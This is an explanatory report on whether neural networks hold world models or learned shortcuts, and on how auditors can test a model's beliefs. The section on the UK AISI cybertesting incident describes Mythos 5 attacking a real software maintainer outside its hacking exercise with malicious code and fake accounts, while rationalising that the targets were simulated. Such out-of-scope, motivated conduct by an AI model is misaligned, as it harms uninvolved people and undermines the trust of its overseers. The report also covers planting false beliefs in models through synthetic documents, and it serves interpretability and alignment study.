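# World model or amortized inference: what the difference means for reading a neural network's beliefs and goals

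## Two ways to describe the same trained network

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit the data. It turns inputs into outputs through layers of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers describe what happens in those layers in two ways. Some say the network holds a world model, meaning stored information about how the variables of an environment depend on one another, and uses it to work out its answers. Others say the network has learned a shortcut from inputs to outputs that skips this working out. Both descriptions can fit the same network's behavior. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a network's beliefs or goals from its internals, because if the shortcut description is right, those beliefs or goals may not be there.

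The term "world model" has several uses. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines one as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. This report uses the term a little more broadly, to include models of facts that don't change over time, and emphasises reuse. A world model can be used to answer many different questions, including ones that didn't come up in training. A street map is a model in this sense, but a memorised set of directions to the station isn't, however reliable the directions are.

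Some variables in a model are in plain view and others are latent, which means that nobody observes them directly: whether a patient has an infection, say, or whether someone has tampered with a camera. Inference means computing what a model implies about the unobserved variables, given the observed ones. Write $x$ for the observation and $z$ for the latent variables. The result of inference is then the posterior distribution, which Bayes' rule gives as

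$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'}p(x\mid z')\,p(z')}.$$

The numerator is usually easy to compute. The denominator is a sum over every possible setting of the latent variables, which with only thirty yes-or-no variables already has more than a billion terms, so in practice almost everyone uses an approximation.

### Paying for inference each time, or once in advance

Variational inference is a family of methods that approximate the exact posterior with a simpler distribution $q$. They adjust $q$ to minimize its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) compares two ways of adjusting $q$.

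The older way fits a separate distribution to every observation. Take observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with latent variables $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and hold fixed any parameters they all share. The method then looks for a separate setting $\nu_n$ for each one:

$$\nu_n^{*}=\arg\min_{\nu_n}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_n;\nu_n)\,\|\,p(z_n\mid x_n)\big),\qquad n=1,\dots,N.$$

A new observation means a new search. Amortized inference instead trains one function $f_\phi$, usually a neural network with weights $\phi$, to output the setting for any observation:

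$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_n;f_\phi(x_n))\,\|\,p(z_n\mid x_n)\big).$$

After training, inference on a new observation takes a single pass through $f_\phi$. It is called "amortized", a term from accounting, because the work of training is done once and spread over all later questions.

One function can't do better than $N$ separate fits, since the separate fits could always copy its outputs. The shortfall is called the amortization gap, and it is sometimes zero. In a linear model with Gaussian noise that Margossian and Blei analyze, the best estimate of $z_n$ is a fixed multiple of the difference between $x_n$ and the average observation, so a function with three learned numbers closes the gap for any amount of data. In a hidden Markov model, where each latent state depends on the one before it, they find that the gap remains even if the function is given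 more of the data.

Accuracy also depends on new questions resembling those used in training. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*, warn that amortized methods degrade as data drift from the training conditions. But when they trained a network to recover regression coefficients under bell-shaped noise, its squared error rose only modestly, from 0.81 on that noise to 0.96 on noise with several peaks. The loss of accuracy seems to depend a lot on the kind of drift.

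### Short rules and large networks

Go is a good place to see the trade-off, because its world model is tiny. The rules fit on a page, and in principle they settle which move is best in every position. Getting from the rules to the move is the expensive part. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, use the game for just this reason: a few simple rules call for a very large network if the network is to play at champion level. (They count this as inference in a broad sense, finding good answers to a query given some knowledge, even though nothing on a Go board is hidden.)

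*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was given the rules of Go but no human games. For each move, a tree search explored possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Training then shifted the network's initial suggestions towards the moves the search favoured, and its evaluations towards the eventual winner. This is almost exactly amortization, because the network learns to output in one pass what the search found through many simulations, 1,600 per move in the first version trained.

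The largest version trained for about 40 days and 29 million games against itself. Its network alone, playing its top suggestion with no lookahead, rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The program that beat the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144 in the same comparison. The full program, with search and five seconds per move, rated 5,185. The trained network was therefore strong without search, but search added more than 2,000 points.

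Beren Millidge turned this contrast into a general distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer computes its response to each new situation as it arises, for example by searching a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer uses a dataset of solved cases to learn a mapping from situations to solutions, then just applies that mapping. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortized one would need training on millions of games.

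With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized optimizer would find the best possible prediction of what solutions look like in its dataset. That prediction is less useful if the dataset contains only mediocre solutions. Millidge expected advanced systems to combine the two but rely mostly on amortization. AlphaGo already combines them. People apparently do too, relying on habit when a task is familiar and planning when it is new and they have the energy.

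In AlphaGo Zero, the rules are in the search code and the shortcut is in the network. In large language models, by contrast, Bengio and Hu say "the world model and the inference machine are one and the same", because a single network, trained end to end, has to both hold the knowledge and produce the answers. They see this as a source of unreliability, since a network big enough to be a powerful inference machine can easily end up with an overcomplicated implicit world model. They would rather make the two separate parts and train them together. A more immediate problem for someone trying to read such a network is that its weights aren't divided into a part that stores knowledge about the world and a part that uses it.

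### One picture, two plans

A small example shows what can go missing. The setting comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) on how to train a network to report facts that its cameras don't show. Suppose a camera films a diamond in a vault. A network receives a plan of action for the vault and predicts whether the camera will show a diamond afterwards. Let D mean that the diamond is there, and T that someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond regardless. The camera shows a diamond if D or T holds, and the two are independent under any given plan.

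Under plan A, P(D) = 0.95 and P(T) = 0.02. Under plan B, P(D) = 0.02 and P(T) = 0.95. The camera fails to show a diamond only when D and T are both false, so the chance of a diamond on camera is 1 − 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.951 under plan A and 1 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.951 under plan B. The four possible states of the vault look like this:

| | Diamond there, camera intact | Diamond there, camera tampered with | Diamond gone, camera tampered with | Diamond gone, camera intact | Camera shows diamond |
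|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.931 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.951 |
| Plan B | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.931 | 0.049 | 0.951 |

Suppose the camera shows a diamond. The camera always shows the diamond when it is there, so Bayes' rule reduces to dividing P(D) by 0.951. That gives 0.95 / 0.951, or 0.999, under plan A and 0.02 / 0.951, or 0.021, under plan B. The picture is equally likely under both plans, but it means the diamond is almost certainly safe under plan A and almost certainly gone under plan B.

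A network that predicts the picture can be right about both plans by outputting 0.951 twice, and it can do so with no internal variable for D. Written out, the quantity it has to match is

$$P(\text{picture}\mid\text{plan})=\sum_{D,T}P(\text{picture}\mid D,T)\,P(D\mid\text{plan})\,P(T\mid\text{plan}),$$

and a function can match the left-hand side without ever computing the terms on the right.

A lot depends on what else the network has to predict. If it must also predict the reading of a scale under the diamond, the two plans lead to very different predictions. Given the same picture, the scale registers the diamond's weight with probability 0.999 under plan A and 0.021 under plan B. Realistic training data probably contain plenty of side evidence like this, which is one of the better reasons to hope that networks represent facts like D. But the evidence has to be the right kind for the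 fact in question, and even then a network could learn the scale's readings as one more set of outputs.

### Three cases

A network that outputs 0.951 could be computing it in several quite different ways. It might store the rule that the picture shows a diamond when D or T holds, along with how plans affect each, and work out the values when given a plan. This would be explicit inference. The network could also use the stored information to answer other questions. If someone seals the camera so that tampering is impossible, the forecast should change to 0.95 for plan A and 0.02 for plan B, and the network could produce these new forecasts without retraining.

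Or training might have produced a shortcut from the description of the plan to a value for D, without anything like a stored rule. D is then a represented latent variable, and later layers combine its value with a similar one for T to produce the forecast.

Alternatively, the network may have no stage that stands for D. Plans that mention a thicker door and plans that mention a photograph taped over the lens might simply share a group of features that correlates with diamonds appearing on camera, and the network might use a direct mapping from those features to 0.951.

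The represented latent variable and the direct mapping are both amortized, but they are different things, and a network that amortizes its inference may still have a belief to read. In the variational formula, the function $f_\phi$ is a shortcut, yet it outputs a distribution over the latent variable $z$, which can be read directly. Whether a network has such a belief depends on which quantity it amortized, D or only the picture. The training method also doesn't determine whether the network uses a shortcut internally. Millidge notes that a network trained to amortize might come to contain a direct optimizer (the worry about mesa-optimizers, discussed later), since for some problems the best way to output solutions is to solve them.

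In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that makes a represented latent variable something one can test for. Split the network into an earlier part $f_1$ and a later part $f_2$. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into the network's input, and $\varphi(w)$ the fact of interest. The activations after $f_1$ contain that fact if there is a simple function $g$, often a linear one, such that

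$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).$$

The function $g$ must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could do the inference itself, and we would learn nothing about the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues ask that no equally simple function be able to recover the fact from the raw input. In a classic example, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment as accurately as the best purpose-built classifiers of the time.

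Li and colleagues call anything that passes the test a "world model". This is a weaker use of the term than the one here, since it doesn't require stored dependencies, but it still excludes some systems that predict perfectly. For example, a look-up table of move sequences can predict every board in tic-tac-toe, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. A latent variable is represented, in the sense used here, only if an outsider can decode its value and the later layers use that value, since they may not use everything that can be decoded.

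### What the outputs leave open

Suppose an auditor has a fixed list of plans and the network's forecast for each. Explicit inference, a shortcut that passes through D, or a large enough lookup table could have produced the same forecasts, so the auditor can't tell from the list alone which one the network uses.

Psychologists have met the same problem in studying people. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to locate a hidden octopus using a scattered cloud of dots and what they had learned about where octopuses tend to hide. Bayesian inference would lead people to rely less on the dots when the dots are more scattered, but so would a learned table with one entry for each trained combination of hiding pattern and scatter. Only a new combination can distinguish the two, because someone who is inferring should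 rely less on an unfamiliar, more scattered cloud straight away. The volunteers didn't do this in the first experiment. In a second experiment, volunteers who were told that the two hiding patterns differed in spread did rely less on the new cloud, though by less than the ideal amount.

New inputs can help with networks too, but only if training didn't cover them, and a big enough training set covers a lot. Some pairs of systems can't be told apart with any input. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of four noisy on-off units. In one, the units feed back into each other, and the other is a one-way chain. At a delay of two steps, every input produces the same output probabilities in both. Recording one interior unit as well as the output gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials, and recording all four units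 takes about four trials.

He and colleagues also derive what such evidence must cost. To establish a claim about a mechanism with error probability at most $\alpha$, any reliable procedure needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^{*}}$$

trials, where $D^{*}$ (no relation to the diamond) is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. When the trials only set inputs and read outputs at that delay, $D^{*}$ is zero for this pair, and a million trials establish no more than one. Their pair differs in feedback and not in whether anything stands for a diamond, but the same formula applies to any claim about the inside of a network.

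### What the weights add

An auditor who has the weights can record the activations on any input. The auditor can also change an activation partway through the computation and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is a causal intervention, and it is the only direct way to find out whether the later layers use a value.

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the vault. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks with a known latent variable. In the simplest task, the network is given pairs $(x, y)$ that follow $y = z^{\top}x$ for some hidden $z$, and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. One design was a standard transformer, which can compare the new $x$ with the examples directly. The other had a bottleneck that forced it to compress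 the examples into a short vector before using the new $x$.

The two designs did about equally well on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but they looked very different inside. A linear read-out recovered the true $z$ from the bottleneck with high accuracy on most tasks, and when the experimenters altered the vector there, the predictions changed to those that would be correct for the altered $z$. The experimenters searched the standard transformer for a place where the same manipulation would work and didn't find one.

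The experiment shows that networks with similar accuracy can work very differently inside. We can't safely conclude from it that the standard transformer was a direct mapping, because $z$ might be spread over many layers and positions in a way the search missed. Surprisingly, having the right variable didn't help much. The bottleneck networks often inferred $z$ correctly but then used it badly, and on most tasks performance on unfamiliar data improved substantially only when the experimenters built in the true prediction rule.

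Full access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique description of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different subnetworks can reproduce the same behaviour, and that several different algorithms can match the same network under causal tests. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) traces part of the difficulty in linear networks, where hidden values can drift continuously while the output stays the same. For a given input, the output of a two-layer linear network depends only on the product $W_2W_1$ of its weight matrices, so replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, can change the hidden values without changing the output.

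An auditor who finds a tidy internal variable still has to work out what it represents. The rule "D or T" treats its two letters alike, so the pictures don't determine which of two internal variables is the diamond and which is the tampering. A network could also keep one variable at 0.951 and the other at zero. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove something similar for networks with an explicit slot for a latent input. In their simplest case the output depends on $W(x+z)$, where $W$ is the weight, $x$ the ordinary input and $z$ the latent input. Replacing $W$ with $W/C$ and $z$ with $(C-1)x+Cz$, for any non-zero $C$, leaves every output the same, but the slot for the latent input now holds part of the ordinary input. They also prove that more data doesn't fix this, because the most probable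 solution stays biased away from the truth.

### Why real networks may mix the cases

Explicit inference, a represented latent variable and a direct mapping are idealisations, and a large network need not use only one of them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, includes a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A language model might retrieve the year and then the host. It might also answer "United States" because that name and hers appear together in its training text. Yang and colleagues built a test set that leaves out questions where such a co-occurrence was likely, because a correct answer doesn't show which route the model took. The same model could use different routes for different actresses.

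The mechanism can also differ between networks whose training differed only in the random starting point. He et al. examined ten such training runs of one small language model, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. All ten were between 91 and 99% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carried the answer, and found one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, three heads in three runs, and five heads in one run.

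Even within a single network, a concept may not be represented in one place. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw exactly the same image of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the others by conventional training. The evolved network built the image from fairly clean, reusable parts, while the conventionally trained networks represented the same regularities in disconnected, redundant pieces. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have this problem too, with separate fragments representing one concept in different contexts. This is still a conjecture from a toy setting, but if it is right, it would be misleading to speak of "the" variable for D, since there could be several.

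Messy training is only one reason the line between the two descriptions is blurred. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Amortized Inference* that one can always fold the step that infers a latent variable into the step that uses it, so where inference ends and prediction begins is partly a matter of convention. Whether a network represents D may also depend on the plan. A vault network could compute D for the kinds of plan that were common in training but use a direct mapping for rare ones, which are likely to be the ones an auditor worries about most.

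## Testing from behaviour whether many answers rest on one belief

An auditor who can't see a network's activations can test whether its answers rest on one belief by asking about the same fact in several ways. If the network has one internal estimate of whether the diamond is in the vault, its forecast for the alarm and its advice on the insurance should both shift when that estimate shifts. If it has a separate shortcut for each question, the answers need not agree. Checking whether answers and actions change together takes little effort and doesn't require access to the weights, so it makes sense to try it first.

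### A scale under the diamond

Suppose the vault network was trained only on the camera, and its camera forecast is 0.951 under both the safe plan A and the unsafe plan B. The auditor asks it how likely the scale under the diamond is to register the diamond's weight. The right forecasts are 0.95 for plan A and 0.02 for plan B.

If the network computes D (the diamond is there) while producing its camera forecast, it only has to learn that the scale's reading varies with D, and a handful of examples could teach it that. With a language model, the auditor can put the examples in the prompt. A network that only forecasts pictures would need a new output and a little more training.

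A direct mapping has no such variable to connect to the scale. It outputs 0.951 for both plans, so any forecast built from that output must be the same for both. If the plans are equally common, the best such forecast is 0.485, halfway between the right answers. Its average squared error is 0.250, compared with 0.034 for a forecaster who uses D.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a direct mapping also has the description of the plan as input. With enough examples, training would build a second shortcut from plans to scale readings, and the network would pass the test. The auditor should therefore check how few examples the network needs and whether it gets the scale right for kinds of plan not in the examples.

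Training on many sensors makes a shared variable more likely. Suppose a thousand features of a plan bear on D, and every forecast is a simple weighted sum. Separate shortcuts for twenty sensors need 20,000 weights. A network that computes D once and passes it to each sensor needs only 1,020, and it can learn faster because every reading from any sensor helps to train the same thousand weights. With one sensor, computing D separately no longer reduces the number of weights (1,001 against 1,000 for a shortcut), which is why the camera-only network is such a bad case. Language models are closer to the many-sensor case, because a huge variety of sentences depend on any well-known fact. Still, training doesn't always find the shared solution. The conventionally trained skull networks that Kumar and colleagues examined would have benefited greatly from shared parts, but they ended up with duplicates.

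### One number behind sixteen answers

Two answers can easily agree by luck, so a reliable test needs many questions and many cases. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case is enough to predict a model's responses to a whole set of prompts. They tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. Depending on the domain, the unknown fact was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

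Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a judgment on a five-step scale, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers, and that the answers are otherwise independent. For decision $j$ their model is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

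where $a_j=1$ means "yes" and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A higher $z$ can only make "yes" more likely, and the larger $\beta_j$ is, the more abruptly the decision flips at a threshold. They treat the stated probability as a noisy copy of $z$, which fixes the scale. The formula has to be this rigid because, with enough flexibility, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

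They fitted $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Replacing $z$ with a pair of numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

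Asking the model for a probability provides most of this predictive power. Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other 15 answers twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the remaining answers, and compared how far each prediction beat chance. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the full set's improvement over chance. For example, if the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. For weak models, the stated probability gave a much smaller share of the improvement, and the full set also predicted less well. An auditor can apparently learn most of what a strong model will do by asking it for a probability, at least on tasks like these, where nothing rewards a false answer.

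The prompts also presented the same choice in different words. For someone who maximizes expected value, being told to act when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to being told that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or being offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weak models acted at different thresholds depending on the wording, and their threshold was often higher for bets. Their answers still tracked one number, but the wording shifted the scale. These effects were mostly absent in the strongest models.

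Strong models' answers could agree because each reflects the same number in the world, even if the models have no internal variable like D. Sixteen unconnected shortcuts, each trained on good data about kidney disease, would all favour testing the sickest patients, so their answers would agree without sharing any internal stage. More capable models presumably have better shortcuts, which would also explain the trend with capability. Smolin and Wilder test whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour. They make no claim about the mechanism and leave open what kind of internal state, if any, a belief requires.

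Borderline cases should help here, since shortcuts that agree about the sickest patients may disagree about the rest. Networks also deviate most from ideal inference in such cases. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from a family of hidden processes for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The networks' predictions came close to the Bayesian one once a sequence was long enough to identify the process. They deviated most near the start, when many processes still fitted the data, and the same was true of larger networks.

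Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder addresses the objection more directly by holding the case fixed. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Since the patient was the same throughout, that half must come from the model. But the shared variable may simply be in the written text. The prompt didn't ask the models to settle on a number while reasoning, but a paragraph that leans towards illness can still influence every answer that follows it. An auditor can read that belief without access to activations, but it tells us little about what is inside the network.

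### Planting a false fact

Another way to make sure a model's answers don't agree just because they are all true is to teach it something false. If its answers then agree with one another and with the falsehood, the agreement must come from what the experimenters put in. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, and some were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. An everyday one was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F.

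They compared three ways of inserting a fact. The simplest is to assert it in the prompt. Mechanistic editing changes selected weights to replace one association with another. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, papers and textbooks written as if the fact were true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the fact had spread by setting tasks that depend on it but don't ask about it. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Mechanistic editing did poorly, often changing one aspect of the fact and leaving the rest alone, much as one would expect from altering a single shortcut among several. After either prompting or document training,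 the model applied the fact in these tasks.

The experimenters challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it, except for the most absurd facts. Making a document-trained reasoning model think for longer had almost no effect. A consistent set of consequences therefore isn't enough to establish a belief, since a model can also produce one by playing along with its prompt, so the auditor also has to challenge the model.

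Slocum and colleagues found that document training spread a fact further than training on paraphrases of a single description, and that the variety of the documents was a main reason. This fits the argument about sensors, because a fact that helps to predict recipes, textbooks and newspaper articles is worth storing once. Some of the spread may be only apparent, because the descriptions behind the documents included likely implications of the fact, and training may have taught some of those directly. That seems less likely for the remote consequences that also showed up in the answers, such as the effect of the new gravity law on the chances of finding planets around other stars.

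In the gravity example, however, the trained model used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who used only one of these tasks would have reached the opposite conclusion about the model's belief from an auditor who used only the other. Perhaps the model retained the correct law alongside the false one, and the type of task determined which it used.

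### When the answer and the action disagree

A mismatch of this kind is more serious when one of the outputs is an attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5. The task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. In the most serious case, the model attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In its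 reasoning the model called its targets "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person. On long tasks, the model works from a periodic summary of its progress. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words like "personas", and applied up to 16 further edits. Some of these stated that the accounts belonged to people outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They ran two branches from each edited summary. In one, the model continued the task with a simulator standing in for the internet. In the other, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

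After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 edits in place it still attacked in every run. When the experimenters also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the mismatch depended on the question. When the experimenters asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, including Mythos 5. A seventh model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, though this may be partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

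One explanation is that the model uses separate mappings to answer and to act. The mapping from the summary to a statement about harm may share little with the mapping from the summary to the next step of the attack, and training for good conduct may have shaped the first more than the second. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Separate mappings would also explain why only 11 to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm.

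Another explanation is that the model had one belief, that the maintainer was real, but a stronger motive to get the flag. People also sometimes do things they know are harmful. The effect of the explicit instruction fits this explanation well enough, since the model was clearly using the summary, and a prohibition changed its behaviour when a description of the harm had not. But a separate mapping for actions could also respond to prohibitions and ignore descriptions.

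The answers themselves were unstable. In the runs with all 16 edits, the experimenters asked the same questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it hadn't discovered anything to justify the change. Another model, which judged only the results of the tool calls, found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in one.

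The justifications were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that somebody had planted the file, although plenty of real programmers have one. The researchers describe this one-sidedness as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at completing the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

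A settled belief shouldn't drift like this without new evidence, so the drift counts against the simple explanation that the network has one belief and a stronger motive overrides it. The network could still have a single belief that shifts towards whatever the task needs. In that case, an answer given at the start of the attack reflects a belief that has changed by the middle. Separate mappings could also explain the drift, because each question comes after a longer record of attacking, and an answer that excuses the attacks may be the most natural continuation of that record.

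It is hard to tell these explanations apart from behaviour alone, because almost any action fits some combination of belief and motive. Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes in many of their prompts, so they could infer a model's belief from its decision. But nobody had told Mythos 5 how much harm was acceptable to get a flag. A useful variation on the replay would give the model an easy, legitimate way to get the flag. If its belief depends on what the task requires, it should stop describing the maintainer as simulated once it no longer needs the attack.

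### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An auditor can do more than check whether a sufficiently capable agent's answers agree. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The world model recovered from the agent's choices is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

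The agent is a policy, a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and $n$ is called its depth. The theorem mainly assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained.

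The extraction procedure consists of offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an agent can lock the vault each night, see in the morning whether the diamond is still there, and always recover a stolen diamond. To find the chance that the diamond survives a night, the auditor offers a choice of two goals covering 100 nights:

- the diamond survives at most $r$ of the nights;
- the diamond survives more than $r$ of them.

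Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing. The auditor raises $r$ from 0 to 100 and watches for the switch from the second goal to the first. A perfect agent switches when $r$ reaches the median number of survivals. If the true chance is 0.95, the median is 95. At $r=94$ the agent still chooses "more than 94", which succeeds with probability 0.62. At $r=95$ it switches to "at most 95", which succeeds with probability 0.56. The auditor concludes that the diamond survives about 95 nights in 100. The test needs only the agent's first moves, so it can be done without waiting 100 nights or putting a diamond at risk. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the full model.

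An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Write $p$ for the true probability of the outcome in question and $\hat p$ for the auditor's estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the example, each night has two sub-goals, locking the vault and getting a particular outcome, and the opening move adds one more, so $n=201$. With a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.023. Four times as many nights would halve this bound. Even an agent that fails often must reveal an accurate model if it can meet the assumption for long enough goals. The bound is less useful for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent may know very little about them.

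Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even part of the model from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and it can know that without knowing how likely the action is to work.

They also tried the procedure on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate results. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem also requires that the agent sees everything, which is a more awkward limitation for anyone interested in hidden facts, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part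 of their environment and to less general agents.

In both titles, "contain" means that the agent's choices, taken together, determine the model. This doesn't show that any stage of the network represents it. The procedure would also work on a table that lists the action a perfect agent would take for every history and goal. It would find the same switch at 95 and return the same estimate, although no entry in the table stands for that probability and looking up an action involves no inference. The procedure works equally well on an amortized policy, which goes from history and goal to action in one learned pass. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

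A complete table would be too large for a network to store, so a network that makes the same choices has to compress them, and a shared variable again saves space. This is a good reason to expect an internal model, but it follows from the limited size of networks, not from the theorem.

The procedure also returns the true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover its beliefs instead, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version is closer to what an auditor wants, but it only works if the agent is pursuing the goals the auditor sets. If it has another goal, its choices may reflect that goal as well as its beliefs, which would make the recovered model wrong.

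## Training a reporter to say what the network knows

An auditor could train a network to answer questions about what it knows, rather than infer this from its choices. Getting the network to report what it knows is the problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In ARC's version of the vault, the forecasting network is called the predictor. An AI system searches through plans for guarding the diamond and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so if one tampers with the camera, people will see a safe diamond in the forecast and approve the plan. ARC wanted a way to ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there.

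### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions. People train it on cases they can judge. ARC suggests letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot, and hoping that the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody understands.

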